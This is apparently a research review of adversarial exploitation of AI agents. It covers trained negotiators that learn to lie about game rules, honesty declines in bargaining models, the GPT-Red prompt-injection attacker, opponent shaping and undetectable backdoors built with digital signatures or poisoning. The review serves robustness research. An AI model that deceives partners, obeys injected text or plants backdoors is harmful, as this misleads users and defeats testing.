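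The rate of self-sabotage is hard to measure in a complicated task. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses a simple arena in which an agent can end the game early by leaving. The share of games that end this way with unfamiliar partners is a clear measure of sabotage, but few tasks have such an obvious exit.

### Bystanders that interfere

An adversary can be a bystander that shares the victims' space but takes no part in their task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains neutral units to disrupt victims in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. The units earn reward when the victims are damaged or delayed. Because a bystander sees only part of what is happening, a network with memory learns to estimate its reward at each step from its own observations, guided by the outcome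 of the whole game.

| Task | Victims' success without attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

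These bystanders have no shared score to sabotage, but they may still leave the victim no way to succeed. If three cars block a road, perhaps no driver could get through. Retraining provides some evidence that the victims could have done better. On one StarCraft map, it raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, so the attack hadn't made winning impossible. But their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%, a much worse tradeoff than for the defended Go programs.

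In another test, victims that used a different form of adversarial training won 82% of games under attack. Their win rate fell to 38% when the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them.

Comparing attack with no attack doesn't show how much of the damage required a learned adversary. Extra cars driving at random might also cause crashes. Separating the two effects would require testing the victims with the same number of untrained agents, much as Gleave and colleagues tested their robots against random and limp opponents.

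*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar criticism of the earlier attack by a hostile teammate. When one member of a team turns against the others, the team also loses that member's help. In the paper's experiments, making one teammate act at random could severely increase the failure rate, though the paper gives no figure. The same problem applies to any attack from inside a team. Unless the adversary does clearly more harm than a teammate acting at random, the team's failure may show only that it needed every member to do their part.

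## Can language-model agents be exploited by partners trained against them?

When two language models haggle over a price, both gain from a deal, but a better price for one is worse for the other, so they are partly teammates and partly opponents. An attacker can train a second model to bargain with a frozen copy of the first, the same method used against Go programs. Several teams have done this since late 2025, and the trained models have mostly gotten better terms than the frozen ones. It is much less clear that they found weaknesses as specific as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

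### A game of ten coins

The experiment closest to the Go attack uses the negotiation game Trust-and-Split. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) designed the game so that players have to talk to do well.

Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values every coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Neither can see the other's hand, so each sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If player $a$ claims $p_a$ coins and player $b$ claims $p_b$, player $a$ receives

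$$\frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\; p_a + p_b)}.$$

Both players get what they claimed if the claims add up to ten or less. Otherwise, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. The game then reveals the hands and claims, so players can detect a lie and respond to it in later rounds.

The players score the most together when they tell the truth and give all ten coins to the player who values them more. This earns 100 points a round, or an average of 50 each, since both players hold the winning hand equally often. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points. A player who always claims ten coins averages at least 27.5, whatever the partner does.

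### What the small model learned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The small model's reward was its own points. They trained it with GRPO, running several games with the same sequence of hands and reinforcing the choices that earned more points than the average of the other games.

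The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their scores kept growing. These results are averages over three training runs.

The small model had learned to misstate the rules. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B holds rock and the small model holds scissors. The small model writes that scissors beat rock, so the coins are worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B agrees. Piche and colleagues found that its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was deceiving it.

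They repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, also at low reasoning effort. The trained model began exploiting it after roughly 150 steps, and again misstated which hand wins. They did only one run because access to GPT-5 nano was slow and expensive. But two separately trained exploiters learned the same lie, which suggests the two victims share a weakness.

Each run took about 56 hours on one H100 GPU and cost around $300 in GPT-5 nano fees. The cyclic attack on KataGo needed far more computation.

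The small model's reward didn't depend on its partner's losses, so it had no incentive to do harm. Unlike in Go, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Suppose the victim holds the winning hand, believes the lie and claims nothing. The liar gets ten coins that are worth 10 points to it but would have been worth 100 to the victim. Strictly speaking, the small model is a selfish partner rather than an adversary. Rewarding it for its partner's losses could have brought back the problem of self-sabotage.

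These results show that a trained partner can exploit both models, but they do not show that training is necessary. A partner already profits against a cooperative player by claiming every coin, and a person could write a script that misstates the rules in every round. Playing GPT-OSS-120B against an honest but greedy partner, and then against a scripted liar, would show how much of the damage required training. Another useful test would be to raise the victim's reasoning effort, much as Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search.

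### Deception as a by-product

Other bargaining experiments also produced deception without rewarding it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two language models trade cheap goods such as a bag of rice. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. In each round, both send a message and an offer, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's.

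The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer or a seller against an untrained copy, rewarding it only for its share of the possible gains. Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. Trained sellers raised it by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the learning algorithm. The 47% increase put the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer traded at a loss on average.

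Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating fell by 0.35 for buyers trained for profit and by as much as 0.72 for sellers. Commercial models tested without this training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored well below the neutral midpoint of 2 when they knew something their partner didn't. The training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to be dishonest.

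The buyer's losses are less alarming than they sound, because a simple check on its bids would prevent them. The price is the midpoint of the two offers, so a buyer can pay more than its limit only by bidding more than its limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The fall in honesty is more worrying, since a check on bids would not catch it.

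### Exploiters or just better bargainers?

A trained bargainer may win because it has found a flaw in its partner or because it has become good at bargaining. The Go researchers ruled out general skill as the explanation by showing that their adversary loses to amateurs. None of the negotiation experiments includes a comparable test, and some of their results point towards general skill.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller built on the same model. The buyer's reward for a deal was

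$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|},$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the price. A reward of 1 means that the buyer got the item at cost, and 0 means that it spent its whole budget or made no deal. The training program blocked any seller's reply that went below cost, so the buyer could not learn to profit from that kind of mistake.

Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, and many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then made more moderate offers, and later went back to low ones but argued for them more persuasively. For one product with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56, while the trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

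The trained buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against. It scored 0.408, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.182 as the buyer against the same seller. Both buyers had scored about twice as much against the training seller, so GPT-5.4 seems to be a tougher seller. If the trained buyer had mainly learned the training seller's quirks, its advantage over the other buyer should have shrunk by more than half.

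Liu, Chen and colleagues then tested several buyers against sellers with difficult personalities:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |

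The researchers scripted these sellers by instructing the model to plead, threaten or refuse, and no seller learned anything about its buyer. The general-purpose models did poorly against all of them, which the researchers attribute partly to "artificial empathy" for the begging seller. The table doesn't support that well, because begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.022, less than it lowered the trained buyer's. Insults lowered scores far more. The unyielding seller refuses nearly every offer, so a low score against it is mostly unavoidable.

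If an insulting seller can cut GPT-5.4's result by more than two-thirds, any rude person might expose this weakness, so it isn't one that only a few partners can reveal.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* provides better evidence of an exploiter fitted to particular partners. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained seller models of four sizes against frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers. The contracts had seven to ten terms, and the seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal. They then tested the sellers on two buyers not used in training, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

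Most of the sellers improved against these new buyers. The best 12-billion-parameter version scored 0.601, up from 0.525 before training. But the average score doesn't show that one version of the smallest seller, trained with a much higher learning rate, improved mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers. It scored 0.175 higher against that buyer than against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with a difference of 0.03 to 0.08 for other versions of the same seller.

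The result comes from one training run, and with only one buyer from each family, Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether a difference is due to the family or the particular model. A higher score for the seller also doesn't necessarily mean a loss for the buyer, since the two sides cared about different terms and could both gain from a good exchange.

A 2026 follow-up, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, describes a seller that learned to bargain against fixed copies of the trained 30-billion-parameter buyer. The study also tests the seller on supposedly unfamiliar buyers, but these are versions of the same buyer saved slightly earlier or later in training, so this is an easy test of whether the seller's strategy transfers to other buyers.

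### Predictable choices in current models

In a small enough game, an opponent can find a best response by counting the victim's choices, without reinforcement learning. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) applied this method to six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The game is a version of matching pennies. The row player picks Top or Bottom, and the column player picks Left or Right. The row player wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), while the column player wants to mismatch. Foster raised the row player's prize for matching on Top to as much as eight times the base amount. At equilibrium, the row player should still choose Top only half the time, because a column player who expects Top will play Right.

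When they could reason before answering, the six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of games with the largest prize. A column player who always plays Right would then earn 30% to 33% more than at equilibrium. In a sample of their written reasoning, some models worked out the equilibrium correctly but still argued for a single choice. People make the same mistake, and 96% of subjects in an earlier experiment chose Top.

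Foster then gave the models a random-number tool. To measure exploitability, he used half of each model's answers to pick the opponent's best reply and tested that reply on the other half. The opponent still earned about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six models. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool most of the time, any gain was too small to detect. These figures average over both roles and all the prizes, so they can't be compared directly with the 30% above.

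This is more like the rock-paper-scissors player at the start of the report than like KataGo, because the weakness is easy to find and any opponent who bets on the obvious choice will profit from it. It could still be harmful, because many users may delegate decisions to copies of the same model. As Foster points out, an opponent could then study one copy and use what it learned against the others.

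### A partner that cooperates without being a pushover

Piche and colleagues also tried to train a model that would be hard to exploit. If that were the only goal, it would be trivial in Trust-and-Split, because claiming ten coins every time guarantees 27.5 points. It is harder to earn more than that with cooperative partners without losing points to greedy ones.

Their method, *Advantage Alignment*, changes how much credit an agent receives for an action. Let $A_t$ be the agent's own advantage in round $t$ (how much better the action turned out than expected) and $B_t$ its partner's. The agent learns from

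$$A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term and $\gamma$ makes older rounds count for less. If the agent has recently done well, the sum is positive, and the agent gets extra credit for actions that help its partner. If it has recently done badly, it gets extra credit for actions that hurt its partner.

In Trust-and-Split, $\beta$ was 2 and $\gamma$ was 0.96. If the agent did one unit better than expected in the previous round, and its current action gives the partner half a unit more than expected, that action receives added credit of $2 \times 0.96 \times 0.5 \times 0.96 \approx 0.92$. If the previous round had gone one unit worse than expected, the same generous action would have its credit reduced by 0.92. Over many games, the agent learns to reward fair treatment and punish greed. It plays half its training games against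 earlier versions of itself.

The table gives average points per round. The greedy agents were trained to maximize their own points, and the cooperative ones to maximize the two players' combined points.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
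| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against a greedy partner, the new agent loses only 1.3 points relative to the guaranteed 27.5, while the cooperative agent loses 10. The new agent isn't entirely fair, since it takes some advantage of partners that always cooperate.

Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new exploiter against them, the test the defended Go programs failed. Over eight runs, the exploiter learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more than cheating did.

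The result is encouraging, but the researchers tried only one exploiting algorithm, GRPO, which had worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Each attack took about 12 hours on one processor, and judging by the Go attacks, a much longer search might still succeed. The training method is also unreliable: two of its eight runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text.

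In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), language models attacked other language models over up to 15 rounds, and the attackers revised their approach after each failure. They followed prompts and received no training. Three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one alone, though they made three times as many attempts. Attackers limited to their first round succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 8% to 17% over all the rounds.

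### An attacker trained against many defenders

Unlike a Go adversary, a language model's partner can write anything, and the model takes all of it as input. This blurs the distinction between acting in the world and tampering with the victim's view of it. For example, a false statement about the rules is a legal move in Trust-and-Split, but it affects only what the victim believes.

A message can also contain instructions. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider places text where a model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, hoping the model will follow that text instead of its user. The outsider need not have any role in the task.

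OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find such attacks, alongside a population of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). In each exercise, GPT-Red may change one piece of untrusted content that the defender will read, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack is valid and succeeds, while the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing its original task. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

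An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did better against it and worse against others, as the Go adversaries did. When an early version trained against nine frozen defenders, it found different attacks for different models. An attack that beat one defender didn't always beat the rest, so some of the weaknesses it found are specific to particular models.

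GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three goals the researchers set, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This shows that an attacker can practise on a stand-in for its target, as did Pelrine's wins against Go programs he had no access to.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but held out the stronger half of one set of attacks and some entire types of task. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6 itself, in scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, a lower rate than against any earlier model tested.

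That figure is an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once more than half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the test left out a deployed model's other safeguards, so the actual risk could be higher or lower.

The more important limitation is that GPT-Red had already finished training when it attacked GPT-5.6. It produced new attacks, but Wallace and colleagues don't report retraining any attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red is more flexible than the old Go adversaries because it can probe an unfamiliar model and adjust, so its failure is stronger evidence of robustness than theirs was. But it doesn't show what an attacker would find after several weeks of training against GPT-5.6 alone.

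### Victims that change

An attacker may not have those weeks, because companies replace commercial language models often, whereas KataGo's 2022 network is still available to attack. Within a year, the OpenAI models in these experiments went from GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Luna. An exploit is useful for longer if it also works on the next model, and the evidence on that is mixed. When the researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on older GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models as on the newer ones, but the newer ones were still somewhat vulnerable.

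A model might also learn from the interaction as it happens. This could protect the victim, since a loss would teach it to play differently. But it also exposes the victim to opponent shaping, in which a partner influences what the victim learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model to shape another that was still learning.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. They played five consecutive matches of 20 rounds each, using simple games in which each player chose between two moves. The partner updated its weights after every match to earn more in the next one. The other player, the *shaper*, updated its weights only after all five matches, so its reward included the effects of its play on what the partner had learned. Its input included a running count of past outcomes but not the partner's weights.

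| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. By the end, the partner was cooperating with a player that nearly always defected. Defecting would have earned the partner at least 1 point a round, so its own learning had led it to a policy far worse than its best response.

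The same method can help both players. In the stag hunt, the best outcome requires both to take a risk. Ordinary learners usually made the safe choice, but the shaper led its partner to the best outcome in every run. The shaper's effect on its partner depends on the game's payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, for example, a selfish learner lied to GPT-OSS-120B but cooperated with a partner that punished greed.

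Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered with a single letter and couldn't send messages. Larger models that negotiate in words might be harder to steer, or they might give a shaper more ways to steer them. Still, the experiment is evidence against relying on continued learning to keep a victim safe, because a model can acquire new weaknesses from the partner it is learning from.

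## What do these results imply about a partner nobody has met yet?

A developer can test an agent only with the partners available, but after release the agent will meet others. The test results predict how it will do with these new partners only if they resemble the old ones. The attacks on robots, Go programs and language models show how misleading test results can be when the new partners are different. Extending these findings to another agent requires several more inferences, only some of which are supported by experiments.

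### The argument step by step

1. The agent did well against every partner its developers tried. *(Observed.)*
2. This record limits how often the agent fails with partners drawn in the same way. It puts no limit on how badly the agent does against a partner outside the sample. *(Mathematics.)*
3. Some agents with excellent records fail badly against a few unusual partners. *(Experiments show this, most clearly for KataGo.)*
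4. Someone who can practise on a frozen copy of such an agent can find one of those partners. *(Experiments show this for particular victims, levels of access and amounts of compute.)*
5. Ordinary results don't reveal which agents have such a weakness. *(Experiments support this. The version of AlphaZero that won most of the games between the two was also the easier one to exploit.)*
6. The agent in step 1 may therefore have such a weakness. *(Inference.)*
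7. If a partner that exposes the weakness ever turns up, the agent will fail against it. *(This follows from step 6, but whether such a partner turns up is a separate question.)*

The first five steps could all be true of an agent with no serious weakness, so the likelihood of the possibility in step 6 depends on how common these weaknesses are among similar agents. There is strong reason to suspect a weakness in another Go program trained by self-play, because new adversaries beat every defended program that Tseng and colleagues tested. Nobody has a comparable count for agents trained differently on other tasks.

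An exact calculation can also block step 6. The poker strategy Cepheus has an excellent record too, but its makers calculated the most any opponent could win from it, and the amount is tiny.

### What 300 good results rule out

Suppose a developer draws 300 partners at random from a large population, and the agent fails with none of them. If it really fails with a fraction $p$ of the population, the chance of such a clean test is

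$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests would be 4.9%. So a developer who sees none can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after $n$ such tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

The calculation assumes that the agent's later partners will come from the same population, and that one meeting is enough to reveal a failure. The second assumption was false for the rock-paper-scissors player that threw too much rock, because its weakness showed only over hundreds of games.

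Even when both assumptions hold, 1% may not be good enough. An agent that fails with 1% of partners will fail, on average, with ten of every 1,000 it meets. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles.

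They also measured how slow random testing can be. A simulated humanoid that only had to stay standing fell about once in 110,000 attempts from random starting positions. A tester would need around 330,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the 300,000 used to train the humanoid. A guided search typically found a fall within 33 attempts. In simulated driving, the guided search typically found a crash in 5 attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

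Uesato and colleagues guided the search by training a network to predict which starting positions would cause failures. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. These failures came from starting positions rather than partners, but the same calculation applies to partners.

The method works only if an agent's earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one, which isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues found that after an adversary had learned to beat an early KataGo network, it did poorly at first against later ones.

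### A weakness behind twelve moves

Suppose the agent fails only if its partner makes 12 particular moves in order, with four options each time. There are $4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible sequences, so a random partner finds the right one about once in 16.8 million tries. The chance that the developer's 300 partners include it is about 1 in 56,000, so the test would almost certainly miss this weakness, even though the developer is right that the failure rate is below 1%.

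How hard the sequence is to find deliberately depends on what the searcher learns from a failed attempt:

| When the searcher learns whether the moves so far are right | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| After every move | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| After every third move | 4 × 64 = 256 |
| After every sixth move | 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 |
| Only after all twelve | 16,777,216 |

With feedback after every move, the searcher tries the four options for the first move until one is right, then goes on to the second. Finding the whole sequence this way takes 30 tries on average. With feedback only at the end, each failure rules out only one sequence. If every sequence is equally likely, no method does better than guessing without repeats, which takes 8.4 million tries on average.

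The adversary that attacked KataGo got plenty of feedback during training. It began against weak early networks and learned something even from the games it lost. The attack was also easier to find because many sequences of moves lead to a vulnerable ring. Wang and colleagues point out that the cyclic attack doesn't depend on exact moves or positions, which is part of why a person could learn it.

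### When searching is no better than guessing

A malicious developer can create a weakness that gives a searcher no useful feedback. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

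Their first construction uses a *digital signature*. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The company treats one part of each application as a message $m$ and another part as a possible signature $\sigma$, and adds a signature check to the original classifier $h$:

$$\tilde h(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer the attacker wants} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

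An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature, so random tests won't trigger the backdoor. A guided search does no better, because an almost correct signature gets the same answer as a completely wrong one. The tester faces the same problem as in the twelve-move example with feedback only at the end, but with far more combinations to try.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.
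- The tester has limited computing time. (Technically, it grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.)
- The tester can submit inputs and see the answers but can't inspect the classifier. Someone who reads the code might notice the signature check, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it without the key.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the network's weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of network in which the first layer stays random. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect. Most practical networks are trained much further after their random start,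 and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training.

The theorems are about classifiers, but the signature trick should also work on agents, because an agent's policy also turns an input into an output. A partner would have to be able to put enough information into what the agent observes, for example through a message or a long series of moves. If this inference is right, no efficient test based only on an agent's behaviour can certify every possible agent as safe.

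Weaknesses in honestly trained agents may be easier to find than planted backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish backdoors from natural flaws, which anyone might discover without a key. KataGo's trouble with rings was a natural flaw, and an ordinary learning algorithm found it.

Whether a defender can recover a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. Many attackers use *poisoning*, adding examples with false labels to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a rule that enters training only through such labels can't be cryptographically hard to recover. If training on labelled examples produces a model that follows the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it.

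Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. This result doesn't apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because those backdoors don't depend on labels.

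However, Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding the first one may be the hardest part. Similarly, KataGo's developer could train the program on the cyclic attack only after somebody discovered it.

### Why a successful attack proves more than a failed one

In a zero-sum game, any adversary $\hat\pi_\alpha$ gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability:

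$$\mathrm{ex}(\pi_\nu) \ \ge\ v_\nu - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \hat\pi_\alpha).$$

Whatever an adversary wins from the real victim is evidence of a weakness, no matter how the attacker found the adversary. Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker who can't query the victim's policy directly can train an approximation of it and search against that, though the resulting adversary will probably be weaker.

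A Go player using an equilibrium strategy wins at least half of their games on average if the players alternate colours. The cyclic-adversary won 72% of its games against KataGo at ten million visits. Even the low end of the confidence interval, 58%, is more than half, so KataGo was not playing an equilibrium strategy.

A failed attack gives no upper bound. Timbers and colleagues illustrate the problem with very simple players of limit hold'em, for which the exact answer is available. Their own search learns from experience, while the older one uses built-in poker knowledge. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, added over both seats:

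| Victim | Exact value | Learned search | Poker-specific search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Acts at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

The poker-specific search does slightly better against the player who always calls but misses over a third of what it could win from the random player. A tester without the exact values couldn't tell how much either search had missed.

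More computing time can also change the result, by an amount that is hard to predict. When Wang and colleagues stopped attacking KataGo's May 2023 network, their adversary had a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. They roughly estimated that reaching 90% would take 10,000 GPU-days. A year later, Tseng and colleagues trained the same adversary for 293 more GPU-days, and it won 75% of games against a newer network that had practised more on rings. The two networks were different, so this doesn't disprove the estimate, but it is a reason not to treat such estimates as safety margins.

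A failed search is still some evidence that an agent has no serious weakness, provided the tester knows how often the method succeeds. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has one. If the search finds such weaknesses 80% of the time when they exist, a failure lowers that chance to 17%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 47%. A tester can estimate the success rate by trying the search on agents with known weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues did with the simple poker players.

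### KataGo's years of public use

KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have since used it for practice games and for analysing their own play. Wang and colleagues attacked it about three years later. As far as they know, nobody had previously exploited the weaknesses they found.

People had found other weaknesses in Go programs by then. Many programs misjudge *ladders*, long diagonal chases across the board that beginners learn early, and they have sometimes missed that a very large group was about to be captured. KataGo's developer added a separate ladder-reading module and gave the network information about how many liberties groups have, but KataGo still misjudged rings.

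Public use was therefore a real test of KataGo, but it did not reveal the most damaging weakness yet found in the program. Users probably did encounter that weakness occasionally. According to KataGo's developer, large rings that matter occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand. At one in 2,000, for example, 100,000 games would contain about 50. But a user who saw KataGo lose such a group could easily have taken the loss for a rare mistake, and Wang and colleagues say nobody knew that an opponent could exploit rings consistently.

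The attacked network dates from 2022, so the public had been testing that exact version for less than three years. This makes little difference, because several older programs also misjudged rings.

### Would such a partner ever turn up?

Most partners want to play a game, finish a task or make a sale, and don't spend weeks looking for an agent's weaknesses. If an agent meets only a few ordinary partners and a failure would do little harm, its average results are probably a good enough guide.

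But a partner can find a weakness without looking for one. The small language model that learned to misstate the rules to GPT-OSS-120B was rewarded only for its own points. Something similar could happen in a market without deliberate training. Suppose 1,000 programs trade with the same agent, and their owners keep copying the most profitable ones with small changes. Strategies that exploit the agent will spread, even if none of the owners knows about the weakness. This is an inference from how selection works, because the experiments trained one partner at a time and none followed a real market.

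The twelve-move example suggests when this would happen. If each correct move brings a little extra profit, selection can act on every move, and the programs could find the whole sequence quickly. If only the complete sequence earns a profit, selection can't help until a program finds it by luck. With 1,000 programs each trying one random sequence a day, that would take about 46 years on average. After the first success, though, the others could copy it at once.

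A deliberate attacker may not have access to the exact agent. This makes an attack harder, as the trained Go adversary's low win rates against unfamiliar programs show. But it is not a reliable defence, because a person who had learned the cyclic attack from games against KataGo could use it on programs he had no access to. A company that keeps its agent on its own servers can at least limit how often anyone practises against it. The developer should still look for weaknesses, since the developer always has full access.

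Regular updates also make an attacker's work harder. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against the May 2023 network, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. It won only 13% of games against a smaller KataGo network trained on the same data as the May 2023 one. An attacker may therefore need a somewhat different adversary for each version. But retrained adversaries have learned to beat the defended versions of KataGo every time researchers have tried, and owners of safety-critical systems often avoid updates.

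Updates may not remove a planted backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious developer can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that further training by gradient descent (the standard method) doesn't change it. The owner would have to replace the network or alter it some other way.

People have hidden weaknesses too, which swindlers exploit, but these results give less reason to distrust people than programs, because an attacker can practise against a program more easily. Nobody can freeze a copy of a human negotiator and rehearse against it a million times, which is roughly what the cyclic-adversary did with KataGo. A trick that works on a program will also work on every identical copy, whereas people differ enough that it may fail on the next one.

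### Is Go a fair guide to other tasks?

Tseng and colleagues argue that a Go program should be easier to protect than most other systems. It plays far better than any human, its opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and the game is zero-sum, so making the program harder to exploit doesn't have to make it worse at ordinary play. If researchers can't yet protect such a program, Tseng and colleagues expect it to be even harder to protect systems that do more open-ended tasks.

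Go also has features that help an attacker. One captured group can decide the game, and the program has to play on even when its position looks strange. By contrast, a warehouse robot can stop and call for help, and a trading program can have a loss limit. Such measures reduce the damage without removing the weakness. An attacker with enough computers can also practice on a million games of Go without being stopped. Practicing a million times with real cars would be much harder, unless a simulator were accurate enough to replace them.

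Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences, but they didn't test any such system. Driving also differs from Go because it is cooperative. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for their robots because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task. A reckless driver can hurt a perfectly good one, so harm on the road is not by itself evidence of a flaw in the victim.

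The evidence from Go therefore justifies searching for weaknesses in other kinds of agents, but we can't use it to predict how often those searches will succeed.

### What a test report should state

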